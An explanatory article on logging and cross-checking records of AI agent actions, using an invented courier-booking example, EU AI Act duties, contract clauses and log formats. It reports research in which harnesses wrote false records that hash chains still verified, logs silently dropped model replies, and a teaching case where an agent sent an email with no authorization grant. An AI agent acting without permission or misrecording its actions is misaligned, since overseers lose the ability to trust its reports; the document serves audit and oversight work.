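# Keeping and Cross-Checking Records of What AI Systems Do

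## The records that one AI action leaves, and who holds them

Record-keeping for AI systems means writing down, as it happens, what a system produced, what actions it took and which version of it was running. The resulting record, or log, is a file of entries in time order, each describing one event. Engineers read logs to find out why a task failed, and investigators read them after an incident. Logs can also be used to check a firm's claims, such as a promise to customers that a person approves every email its AI system sends. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the article does not name the records that would show whether such a claim is true.

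Several parties can usually record the same action. Cross-checking means getting records from more than one of them and comparing the entries. How much the comparison can prove depends on each party's position relative to the action when it took place.

### The parties

The developer is the organisation that builds a model. It usually also runs the model on its own computers and sells access through an interface that takes in text from the customer's software and returns the model's output. The deployer is the organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority, most often as the developer's customer.

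A model by itself only produces output. It acts through a harness, the software that passes text to the model, reads the reply and carries out any action the reply requests. Each such request is a tool call, which contains the name of a function, such as one that sends an email, and its arguments. An agent is a model that uses tools in this way over several steps to work on a task. Outside services are the systems it reaches at other organisations, such as a bank or a courier.

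One firm can hold two of these positions. For example, a developer that sells a ready-made coding agent may run both the model and the harness. A deployer may also pay a hosting company to run the harness. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) treats an agent's owner and operator as separate parties because an operator with poor incentives could rewrite the agent's traces before the owner reads them.

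*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a run proceeds. The harness starts a list of messages with its standing instructions and the user's request, and sends the list to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the list and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the run reaches its maximum number of steps. The message list normally contains everything, including intermediate results, but the user may see only part of it, depending on the channel and how much detail the deployer chooses to display.

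### One booking, five places to record it

In an invented example, a bicycle-parts wholesaler uses an AI agent to arrange its deliveries. On 7 September a clerk types "send order 4471 to the customer in Bristol for tomorrow", and the agent books a courier. Five systems could each record the booking.

| System | Who runs it | What its log could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model interface | The developer | 10:02:04. The wholesaler's account, the model version, the full message list, and the output: a request to call "book delivery" for order 4471, Bristol, 18 kg, next day |
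| Harness | The wholesaler | 10:02:05. The same request, the call as executed, and the courier's reply: booked, reference C-9053 |
| Network gateway | The wholesaler's IT team | 10:02:05. A connection from the dispatch server to the courier, with its size and duration |
| Authorization server | The wholesaler's identity team | 09:00:00. The warehouse manager approved bookings of up to £50 each to customers' addresses, valid until 18:00 |
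| Booking system | The courier | 10:02:06. The wholesaler's account, address, weight, price of £14.60 and reference C-9053; later, the collection and delivery scans |

The developer can see everything the harness sent to the model and everything the model returned, but not the booking itself. The model only requested the booking, and the harness may have refused the request, changed it or failed to send it. The courier's reply reaches the developer one turn later, as text the harness has added to the message list, so a harness that misreported the reply would mislead the developer too. The developer's copy of the exchange between model and harness can still be very accurate. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept a separate ledger of that traffic outside the harness during a series of test runs. In the 84 runs where it compared the two records, the model provider's stored copy of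 every call matched the ledger byte for byte.

The harness handles both the model's request and the courier's answer, and its log is often the only record of an action that stays on the machine, such as deleting a local file. It cannot observe whether a van turned up or which model the developer actually ran behind the interface. Its log can also have unintended gaps. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, as released. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, or a call with an argument the harness didn't accept, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, and each of the resulting records looked complete.

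A network gateway is a machine that traffic passes through as it leaves the deployer's network. Its log shows when each connection was made and to whom. It shows the contents only if the deployer has set up the gateway to read them, as a mail gateway does with email. Actions inside the dispatch server do not reach the gateway, nor does traffic that leaves by another route. The log also may not identify who sent the traffic. In a teaching case that Zhao constructs, a firm's mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from an agent's account, while the agent's log shows three. Because people can use the account too, the gateway's log does not show who sent the fourth.

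The authorization server issues permissions, which the technical literature calls grants. When the agent contacts the courier, it presents a token as proof of a grant. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), effective logging of permissions includes the chain of delegation behind each one, its scope and period of validity, the policy rule that matched and the approval status. These details don't show whether the agent used the permission. The manager's approval at nine o'clock leaves the same entry whether the agent then books one delivery, twenty or none, unless the courier checks each token with the server. The entry also doesn't show what the manager understood when approving.

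The remaining party is the courier, which receives the booking and has to act on it. Figuera's proposal relies on the receiving service because it was present at the event but has no part in running the agent, so neither the agent nor its operator can forge its signed account of what arrived. However, the courier does not see the clerk's instruction or the model's output, and it cannot distinguish the agent from a person using the agent's credentials. It also has no record of the booking if the agent uses a rival firm.

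### Outputs, tool calls and deployments

These entries record different things, and confusing them leads to faulty comparisons. A record of model outputs holds what the model returned, including any tool calls it requested, while a record of tool calls holds what the harness executed or tried to execute. The two can differ even when both are accurate. In the SWE-agent runs, for example, one model reply contained three tool calls, and the harness carried out none of them.

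A deployment record states which model version runs where, since when, and with which tools, instructions and limits. The wholesaler's might state that the dispatch agent has run on a particular model version since 1 September, with one tool for booking, one for tracking, and a limit of £50 per booking. It would not list the bookings themselves. As Zhao points out, finding out what an agent did requires the record of a run, because a configuration can show only what the agent could do. Judging a run also requires the deployment record, because nobody can judge a £70 booking on 7 September without knowing whether the £50 limit was in force that day.

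To check whether the deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao would compare the identifiers in the run records (model, tool definitions, approval steps and other controls) with the versions in force. But the draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that Zhao examines covers only models and datasets and leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined field for an approval step.

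### Whether the events happened, and whether any are missing

An auditor who receives the harness's log for September needs to check whether the bookings in it took place and whether it contains every booking. Financial auditors make the same two checks on company accounts, and call them occurrence and completeness. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the audits of US listed companies, defines both terms in its standard *AS 1105*. Occurrence means that "recorded transactions have occurred during a given period", and completeness means that the accounts include all the transactions that belong in them.

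To test for occurrence, the auditor picks an entry in the log and looks for the matching record at the courier. The auditor tests for completeness by starting with the courier's bookings and looking for each one in the log. The log alone can't show whether it is complete, however closely the auditor studies it, because an omitted booking has no entry there.

Auditors have an established way to get evidence held outside a company. To check that a company holds the cash it reports, the auditor asks the bank to confirm the balance. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) requires the auditor to exchange the request and answer directly with the outside party, which makes it harder for anyone to intercept or alter either. The standard is based on the premise that evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone, although the auditor should also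 consider whether the outside party has motives of its own. Its examples include using confirmation to test whether reported revenue transactions occurred and whether the company left out any debts or unpaid suppliers' bills.

It also describes a "blank form", which asks the outside party to fill in the balance rather than agree to a stated one. Blank forms may give better evidence but get fewer replies. They seem the better model for checking agents, because a courier that receives the agent's own list of bookings can truthfully confirm every line without mentioning a booking the list omits. A request for all bookings on the wholesaler's account in September should turn up the missing one.

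No log holds every internal state of a model, so completeness also depends on deciding which events must be recorded. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier paper from Zhao's group, limits these to actions that matter to a policy: tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and the handing of tasks to other agents. The paper separates coverage, whether such an action appears in the record, from fidelity, whether the entry has enough fields to reconstruct what happened. An entry reading "book delivery, success" covers the Bristol booking, but without the address and the price it is of little use for checking where the parcel went or whether the price was within the manager's limit.

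### Undisclosed and unauthorised activity

Activity is undisclosed if the party responsible did not report it, and unauthorised if nobody with the power to permit it had done so. Either can occur without the other. If the agent books the Bristol delivery within the manager's limit but the harness drops the entry, the booking is authorised but undisclosed. An unauthorised £300 freight shipment is still disclosed if the harness logs it. Activity can also go undisclosed without anyone intending it. SWE-agent's missing replies, for example, resulted from the way the software handles a malformed turn.

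Comparing the harness's log with the courier's bookings reveals undisclosed activity. To find unauthorised activity, an investigator has to compare the bookings with the grants on the authorization server, and an entry in the harness's log can distract from that check. In Zhao's teaching case, the agent's log lists one email with a confirmation that a user apparently clicked in the chat window, and the mail gateway delivered the email. The authorization server's log, which the example assumes to be complete, contains no grant for it. The agent reported the email openly, but nobody had permitted it in the way the firm's policy required. The click shows only that the agent's own interface registered an event under somebody's account.

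### Why one record is not enough

Two cryptographic tools for protecting records, hash functions and digital signatures, come up constantly in this field. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value that serves as a fingerprint. The definition in NIST's *Hash function* requires that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Changing one digit of the delivery address in a booking changes the fingerprint, so an auditor who holds the original fingerprint can later check whether the booking's text has changed. A signer computes a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can verify who signed the data and that the data have not changed since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* explains that the recipient can also use the signature as evidence to a third party.

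Hashes and signatures protect an entry only from the moment they are made. Dai and colleagues fitted a harness with a hash chain, in which each entry carries the fingerprint of the one before, and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. A record can also mislead without any false entry. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a register of public web addresses whose software stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. The register had stored exactly that many bytes for 74 addresses. The fingerprint of each stored piece is correct, but it doesn't cover anything that may have followed the cutoff.

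It matters more who could have shaped the record when it was made. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by the strongest adversary it would withstand. The agent's own account withstands none. Logs under the provider's control withstand a misbehaving agent but not a misbehaving provider. Higher grades require either an outside witness who holds fingerprints of the log or hardware attestation of the software that produces it.

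Most agents in use today are near the bottom of that scale. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and found none. Three kept an append-only log written by that same software, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind. A language model made these judgments and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. A company's bank routinely keeps its own record of the company's account, but an agent's log, as Zhao observes, has no independent counterpart unless somebody arranges for one.

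Most logs may well be accurate. When Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with their outside ledger, they found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. But nothing within a record showed whether it was one of the 33. Dai and colleagues call such a record hearsay, after the courtroom rule, because it rests on the word of the party whose conduct is in question. A reader without a second account has no way to check it.

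## Agreeing what each party must keep and may see

A second account of what an AI system did is useful only if its holder kept it and will hand it over. In the EU, the AI Act will settle part of this for high-risk systems. These are systems for listed uses, such as ranking job applicants (Annex III of the Act), and AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). The wholesaler's dispatch agent is in neither group, so the Act's logging duties don't apply to the Bristol booking, and the parties have to agree by contract what each will keep and share.

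To see how the duties work, suppose the wholesaler also uses an AI system to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. It buys the system from a recruitment-software firm, which pays a developer for access to the underlying model.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text of the Act as amended in July 2026. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and help both the seller and the deployer monitor it. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.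 For the applicant-ranking system, the recruitment firm has to work out which events to record to serve the article's purposes.

Article 19 covers what the Act calls the provider, the firm that places a system on the market under its own name (here, the recruitment firm). Article 26(6) covers the deployer (here, the wholesaler). Each must keep the automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control" for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other EU or national law, particularly on personal data, can change that period. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years from the date the system goes on the market. An investigator who arrives in the second year may therefore find the ranking system's full technical documentation but none of its logs from the period under investigation.

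The words about control leave gaps. If the recruitment firm hosts the system, it may hold the only log, and these articles don't entitle the wholesaler to a copy. The model's developer also has a record of every exchange with the model, but Article 19 doesn't cover that record, because the high-risk system belongs to the recruitment firm. Article 25(4) helps a little by requiring the recruitment firm and the developer to specify in writing the information, technical access and other assistance that the firm needs to comply with the Act. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 made breaches of this rule punishable by fines. The rule doesn't mention logs, though, so the recruitment firm has to ask for them.

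A deployer can also become a provider without intending to. If the wholesaler dropped the recruitment firm and used a general-purpose assistant to rank applicants, Article 25(1) would treat the wholesaler as the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's logging duties. The assistant's original provider would have to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough to remove that duty.

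None of Articles 12 to 26, 72 or 73 obliges the provider and the deployer to compare their logs or show them to each other. Several come close:

- Under Article 13, the instructions for use must, where relevant, describe how the deployer can collect, store and interpret logs.
- Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance, which may include data from deployers.
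- Under Articles 26(5) and 73, the deployer must tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, and the provider must report and investigate it.
- Under Article 21, the provider must give a competent authority access to the logs it controls if the authority makes a reasoned request.

A regulator could therefore obtain the recruitment firm's log and check it against the wholesaler's. The wholesaler has no such power under these articles.

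### When the duties start

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into Annex I products. Some recent documents still give the earlier date. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format to the Internet Engineering Task Force, states that the logging rules took effect in August 2026. It also states that Article 12(2) requires following recognised standards, but the article contains no such requirement.

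According to the text on EUR-Lex, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private firm could put an applicant-ranking system into service in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and run it for years without a logging duty under the Act.

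The regulation also gives new powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the Act. With some exceptions, the Office supervises AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can order such a provider to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance, and it can fine a provider that disobeys. An order can't recover records the provider has already deleted. These powers matter most where one firm runs both the model and the system, because the customer may then have no log of its own.

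### The logging standards

Two standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. One, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model for events in AI systems. In June 2026, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page listed it as under publication, in final production steps that take up to seven weeks. It had reached its final draft only that spring, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

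The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is further from completion. According to the German electrotechnical association VDE, it is meant to become a harmonised standard, which would let a firm that follows it presume that it meets the matching requirements of the Act. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), relies on ISO/IEC 24970 and has parts on choosing events to log, storage and retention, log protection, privacy, and events that help a deployer monitor the system. None of its headings concerns comparing one party's log with another's. National standards bodies began reviewing the draft on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply.

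According to its cover, the draft should not be referred to as a European Standard. Its text can still change, so if a supplier advertises compliance with it in 2026, the buyer should ask which version the supplier means.

### California and New York

American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, focus on tests and incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

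Neither law requires a log of each action a model takes. Without such logs, a developer would struggle to report an incident accurately within a day, so the deadlines give it a reason to keep them. The deadlines don't entitle customers to see the logs.

### Getting the other side's records

If no statute grants access to a record, a party can obtain it only if its contract provides for that or a court orders it. Zhao counts a claim as auditable only if it names the records that would settle it and who writes them, and an auditor can obtain those records. The access requirement comes from assurance work, where practitioners check that they can obtain the evidence before accepting an engagement. A buyer can make the same check before signing a contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

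Large AI companies sell business customers ways to export records, but similar product names cover very different contents. As these services stood at the end of 2025:

- OpenAI's Compliance API let ChatGPT Enterprise customers export their users' conversations. The audit log of its separate developer platform covered administrative events, such as the creation of an access key, and held no prompts or outputs.
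- Anthropic's Compliance API gave Claude Enterprise customers access to usage data and content, and the company offered an audit-log export as well.
- Microsoft's audit log for Copilot recorded who used it, when, in which application and which files it drew on. The wording of prompts and replies was stored elsewhere, and an administrator had to search for it with a different tool.

The wholesaler's dispatch agent reaches its model through a programming interface, so an export of employees' chats would contain nothing about the Bristol booking. If the contract promised only "audit logs", a list of new access keys could satisfy it. The contract should therefore require a record of every request from the dispatch agent's account and every output returned, with times and model versions.

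Short retention periods can also prevent the comparison. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept text sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. If the wholesaler discovered in December that its September log looked wrong, the developer's copy would probably be gone, even if the contract gave the wholesaler a right to see it. Thirty days is also far shorter than the six months in the AI Act, so a recruitment firm that builds on such a service can't rely on the developer's storage instead of its own.

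### Zero data retention

Some customers want the developer to keep nothing. Under "zero data retention" terms, the developer processes the customer's text and returns an output without storing either, except where the contract allows it. Law firms and hospitals have good reason to want this, because the developer can't leak text it hasn't kept or be made to hand it over in a lawsuit.

Zero data retention also removes a second record of what the model returned. Dai and colleagues could check a provider's copy against their own ledger only because the provider had stored the calls. If the wholesaler had zero data retention, its harness would hold the only record of the model's replies, and if the harness dropped one, the developer could not supply it. The wholesaler could still use the courier's records to check whether a delivery was booked, but not whether the model had asked for it.

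A customer could limit the damage by applying zero retention only to its most sensitive traffic, or by storing its own copy of the model traffic outside the harness. The developer might also agree to delete the text of each exchange but keep a hash and a timestamp. Whoever agrees to the retention terms should know how they will affect later checks. In many firms the privacy team negotiates these terms, and the people who would investigate an incident may learn of them only afterwards.

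### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can override both parties' plans to delete records. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted. The publishers wanted the logs as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

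OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to people outside the case. It said the order affected ChatGPT consumer and Team accounts and API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, although OpenAI had to keep the data it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

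The case shows that a promise to delete data after 30 days holds only if no court orders otherwise, so customers who need certainty have to prevent the data from being stored at all. For an investigator, a preservation order comes too late to save anything already deleted. A contract can let either party suspend deletion sooner, with a simple notice on the day it suspects a problem.

### Personal data and secrets in logs

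A full log of the dispatch agent contains customers' names and addresses, the clerk's instructions and perhaps a password pasted into a message. The applicant-ranking system's log would contain CVs. EU data protection law limits how much personal data a firm may collect and how long it may keep it, and in many cases gives people the right to have their data erased. That right does not cover data that a firm must process under a legal obligation, which would help a firm with duties under Article 19 or 26(6). The wholesaler has no such obligation for its dispatch agent, so it needs another legal ground for keeping the log, such as a legitimate interest in investigating errors, and a retention period it can defend.

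Sharing records is also difficult because the developer may want to hide its internal safety checks and the wholesaler its standing instructions, while the courier has to protect other customers' bookings. Staff may object to a log of everything they ask the agent to do. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, observe that a full trace may expose sensitive data, while a summary may leave out what somebody needs to challenge a decision. They recommend separate views for different readers, all linked to the same action and source record. An auditor would see permissions and policy versions. The customer in Bristol might need only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to get a mistake corrected.

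The parties can also exchange only selected fields. The wholesaler and the courier could compare booking references, times and prices without sending each other any names. That would be enough to find a missing booking, but they would need the text of a customer's email to tell whether an instruction hidden in it had misled the agent.

Replacing text with a hash lets two parties check that they hold the same words without revealing them. Sharif proposes this for an agent's inputs and outputs. If someone later has to erase an entry, a "tombstone" record replaces it to keep the chain of entries intact, and a hash of the original content can remain. Sharif describes this as compatible with the EU right to erasure.

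That seems too confident for short or predictable text. Britain has fewer than two million postcodes in use, so anyone who has the hash of one can compute the hash of every postcode within seconds and look for the match. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this, but both parties then need the same value to compare hashes. Also, if the harness has lost the model's reply, the developer's hash can show that an exchange took place at 10:02:04, but nobody can recover the words from it.

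Most firms would probably do best if each party kept its own full text for a limited period, under tight access controls, and routinely exchanged only selected fields and hashes. If those don't match, an auditor bound by confidentiality can read both full texts and report on the disputed entries.

### Clauses to agree

The wholesaler would need versions of these clauses in its contracts with the developer, the courier and any company that hosts the harness.

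| Clause | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| **Records.** Name each record, its writer, and the accounts and actions it covers. | The customer asks for logs of the agent's activity and receives a list of administrators' sign-ins. |
| **Fields.** Agree which details both sides write, including an identifier for each action. | Both sides kept records, but nobody can tell which entries describe the same booking. |
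| **Retention.** Set the same minimum period on both sides, counted from the date of the action. | One log has expired by the time somebody questions the other. |
| **Zero retention.** List the traffic it covers and what the developer still keeps. | Investigators learn after an incident that the developer's copy never existed. |
| **Access.** State who may request records, in what format, how quickly and at whose cost. The writer sends them directly to the person checking. | The supplier offers a summary months later, or the records pass through the party under investigation. |
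| **Scope of requests.** Allow a request for all activity on an account in a given period. | The supplier confirms the actions it is asked about, and an action missing from the list stays hidden. |
| **Hold.** Let either party suspend deletion by written notice. | Routine deletion destroys the evidence while lawyers discuss whether to share it. |
| **Failures and changes.** Require prompt notice of logging outages, software changes and storage moves. | A gap looks suspicious, or passes unnoticed. In Zhao's teaching case, a storage migration loses an hour of grants, and the auditor can't decide whether an email sent in that hour met the policy. |
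| **Confidentiality.** Specify what each reader sees, what the parties redact or hash, and which auditor may read the full text. | The supplier refuses the whole request to protect other customers, or discloses far more than the check needs. |
| **Subcontractors.** Extend the same duties to hosting companies and model suppliers. | The supplier agrees to hand over a log that it doesn't control. |
| **Comparison.** Fix how often the parties compare records and who must explain a difference. | Both logs sit in storage until an accident, because the law doesn't require anyone to compare them. |
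| **End of contract.** Keep the access rights in force until the retention period ends. | The customer closes its account and loses the records of its last months of use. |

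## Writing and storing entries that can be matched later

The wholesaler and the courier have to agree on what each entry will contain before the agent starts work, because nobody can reliably add a missing identifier months later. They also have to store the entries in a way that shows whether anyone has changed them.

### What an entry should contain

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a tool call by its operation, target, arguments, time, and scope of permission, along with whose authority it uses and evidence of what prompted it. The logging system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also separates the action the model proposed, the command that ran, and the command's effect. If the harness changed the parcel's weight from 18 kg to 8 kg before contacting the courier, the proposal and the command would differ. The system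 omits the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

To be matched later, an entry needs to record the agent and its software version, the model version, the user, the tool, the exact arguments or their hash, the permission relied on, the result and the time. It also needs a correlation identifier, a value shared by every record of the same action. Here is the Bristol booking in two logs, with invented values and shortened hashes.

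| Detail | Harness's log | Courier's log |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | WH-0907-0183 | Customer reference: WH-0907-0183 |
| Time | 10:02:05.310, British Summer Time | 09:02:06, UTC |
| Agent and user | Dispatch agent 2.3, for clerk 17 | The wholesaler's account |
| Model version | As returned by the developer | None |
| Tool or operation | Book delivery | Create booking |
| Arguments | Order 4471, Bristol, 18 kg, next day | Full address, 18.0 kg, 8 September |
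| Permission | Grant G-118, up to £50 | Token for grant G-118 |
| Result | Booked, C-9053 | C-9053, £14.60 |
| Hash of the request as sent | 5e0c | 5e0c |

These entries agree, although few of their lines look alike. The times differ by an hour because the two systems use different time zones, and the harness turned "next day" into a date before sending the request. Only the correlation identifier, the grant, the booking reference and the hash match exactly. The courier never received the clerk's number or the model version, so neither can be checked against its log.

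Separate fields also make entries easier to find. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and searched for them. A text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 entries, only one of which was correct. Searching the relevant field returned just that entry. The researchers created both the failures and the searches and compared their system with plain text logs, so the advantage over a mature logging product is probably smaller.

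Sharif's draft requires two entries for each outside action by a high-risk system, one before the action and one after it. If the harness crashes in between, the earlier entry survives, and somebody can ask the courier whether the booking went through. But the harness itself fills in the field that marks each entry as written before or after the action, so a dishonest operator could write both entries afterwards.

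### Correlation identifiers

Each system that handles the booking uses its own identifiers. The developer's response has one, the tool call inside it has another, and the courier issues reference C-9053. Matching on the courier's reference is unreliable because it doesn't exist until the courier accepts the booking, and the harness receives it only if the reply arrives. If the reply is lost, the harness lacks the reference for the kind of booking that someone will later need to trace.

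The harness should therefore create an identifier before it sends the request, log it and include it in the request. The courier has to store the identifier, perhaps in the field it already offers for a customer's own reference. The harness should also log the identifiers of the model's response and of the tool call, to connect the booking with the developer's record.

One instruction can lead to several requests, since an agent might ask for a price before it books. To link these requests, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives every record its own identifier, a trace identifier shared by all records of the same task, and a parent identifier that points to the event that led to it. In the paper's sample records, an agent's request to create a calendar event points back to the user interaction behind it. The trace identifier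 can travel inside the access token or in the headers of a web request, so the receiving service can copy it into its own log.

A shared identifier reduces privacy. If the wholesaler's agent uses the same identifier with the courier, the bank and a customer's purchasing system, those firms could combine their logs and reconstruct the wholesaler's dealings. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier. The wholesaler would keep the list that connects them and give it to an auditor when needed.

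### Why matching fails

If the courier doesn't store the harness's identifier, the auditor has to match on address, weight and time. That usually works for a small firm with a few deliveries a day. It fails when two identical parcels go to the same customer on the same afternoon and one of the bookings is missing from the harness's log, because the auditor can't tell which booking is missing.

Even when both parties record the time honestly, their logs can show different times for the same action. If the courier's clock runs three seconds slow, its log shows the booking arriving before the harness sent it. Sharif's draft requires agents to synchronise their clocks and raise an alert when the drift exceeds 100 milliseconds, but the draft doesn't bind the courier. Systems can also record the time of different moments in the same action. In the draft's sample log, a payment entry marked as written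 after the action has a timestamp of 14:00:00.320 and a duration of 890 milliseconds, so the timestamp must refer to the start. A bank that recorded the end of the payment would show a time almost a second later. It's safer to match entries by identifier and then compare the times. A steady three-second difference across all matched pairs points to a slow clock, while a single pair that differs by ten minutes needs an explanation.

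Retries can leave the two parties' logs with different numbers of entries. Suppose the courier accepts a booking but its reply times out, so the harness sends the request again. If the harness logs both attempts as one entry and the courier doesn't detect the duplicate, that entry corresponds to two bookings. If the courier detects the duplicate and keeps one booking, the harness may have two entries for it. Both parties can still match their entries if a retry keeps the original identifier and adds an attempt number.

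Two programs can store the same information and compute different hashes, because a hash function works on the exact bytes of a file. The programs might list the city and the weight in different orders, or one might write 18 and the other 18.0. Engineers deal with this by converting the data to a canonical form, a single agreed layout, before hashing it. Sharif's draft uses a canonical form of JSON, the text format that most web services exchange. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose CBOR, a binary format, because they consider JSON too prone to such variations. Because the formats differ, hashes from these two systems would never match, even for identical bookings.

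A canonical form also doesn't remove every difference. Computers can store the "é" in a customer's name as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look the same on screen. Both formats keep whichever version they receive, so the two sides have to standardise the text before hashing it. The simplest solution for the wholesaler and the courier is to hash the request exactly as it crossed the network, before either system reformats it.

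### The main formats

Developers can choose from several published formats, but none is finished. The one closest to everyday use comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines how software reports its activity to monitoring tools. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies field names for records of model calls and tool calls. A "span" is a record of one operation from start to finish.

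OpenTelemetry's defaults suit engineers debugging software better than they suit auditors. For a successful tool call, the only required field is the type of operation. The conventions recommend including the tool's name and the call's identifier, but leave out the arguments and results unless somebody turns them on, because this data can be large and contain personal information. For live systems with sensitive data, the conventions suggest keeping the full text in separate storage and putting a reference to it in the span. They also allow sampling, in which monitoring software keeps only some of the spans to save space. A sampled log can't pass a completeness test, so the wholesaler would have to turn sampling off for its agent's actions.

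Sharif's draft requires more in each entry, including an identifier for the agent, its software version, the outcome and a hash of the arguments, but it prohibits storing the arguments themselves. Its identifiers connect entries within one session, but no other party has to store them. Kuehlewind and Birkholz focus on records from several parties, and their design is the closest to what cross-checking needs. However, they describe the field names in their samples as placeholders for specifications that nobody has written yet.

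| Detail of a tool call | OpenTelemetry | Sharif | Kuehlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier shared between parties | Trace identifier; call identifier recommended | None required | Trace identifier in every record |
| User | No field in the tool entry | Only if a person overrides the agent | The person the agent acts for |
| Arguments | Full text, off by default | Hash only | None in the sample |
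| Permission | No field in the tool entry | Type of credential, optional | Scope and expiry time |
| Result | Error type; full result off by default | Outcome, and a hash of the reply | None in the sample |
| Model version | In the entry for the model call | Optional | None in the sample |

All three can still change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to OpenTelemetry's AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had "Development" status there, with no official release. Older software may also keep writing the old field names by default, so two suppliers can both support OpenTelemetry but produce logs whose field names don't match.

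The other two formats are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews them. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft will expire on 19 November 2026 and Sharif's on 19 February 2027. Sharif's second version made the before-or-after field mandatory, so a log that followed the first version no longer conforms.

A firm that needs records now shouldn't wait for any of these to settle. It can use OpenTelemetry's field names where they exist, add fields for the user, the permission and the shared identifier, and record the format version in every entry. The contract should list the fields themselves, because logs could satisfy a clause requiring "OpenTelemetry logs" and still omit the arguments and the result.

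### An inventory of deployed systems

The wholesaler can keep its deployment records in an inventory with a row for every AI system it runs. Each row names the system's owner as well as its model version, standing instructions (often called the system prompt), tools and limits. When something changes, the wholesaler adds a new row and keeps the old one. Two rows for the dispatch agent might look like this:

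| | Configuration 12 | Configuration 13 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 September, 08:00, to 9 September, 17:30 | From 9 September, 17:30 |
| Owner | Warehouse manager | Warehouse manager |
| Harness version | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Hash of the instructions | 3b7e | 90af |
| Tools | Booking, tracking | Booking, tracking, cancellation |
| Limit per booking | £50 | £80 |

An auditor who saw only the current row in December would wrongly conclude that a £70 booking on 7 September was within the limit. The hash identifies the exact version of the instructions, but the wholesaler also has to keep the text.

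Recording the model version takes some care because developers often sell access under a general name and change the model behind it. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model the customer requested and the model that answered, which in its examples are "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". An inventory that lists only the general name won't show when the model changed.

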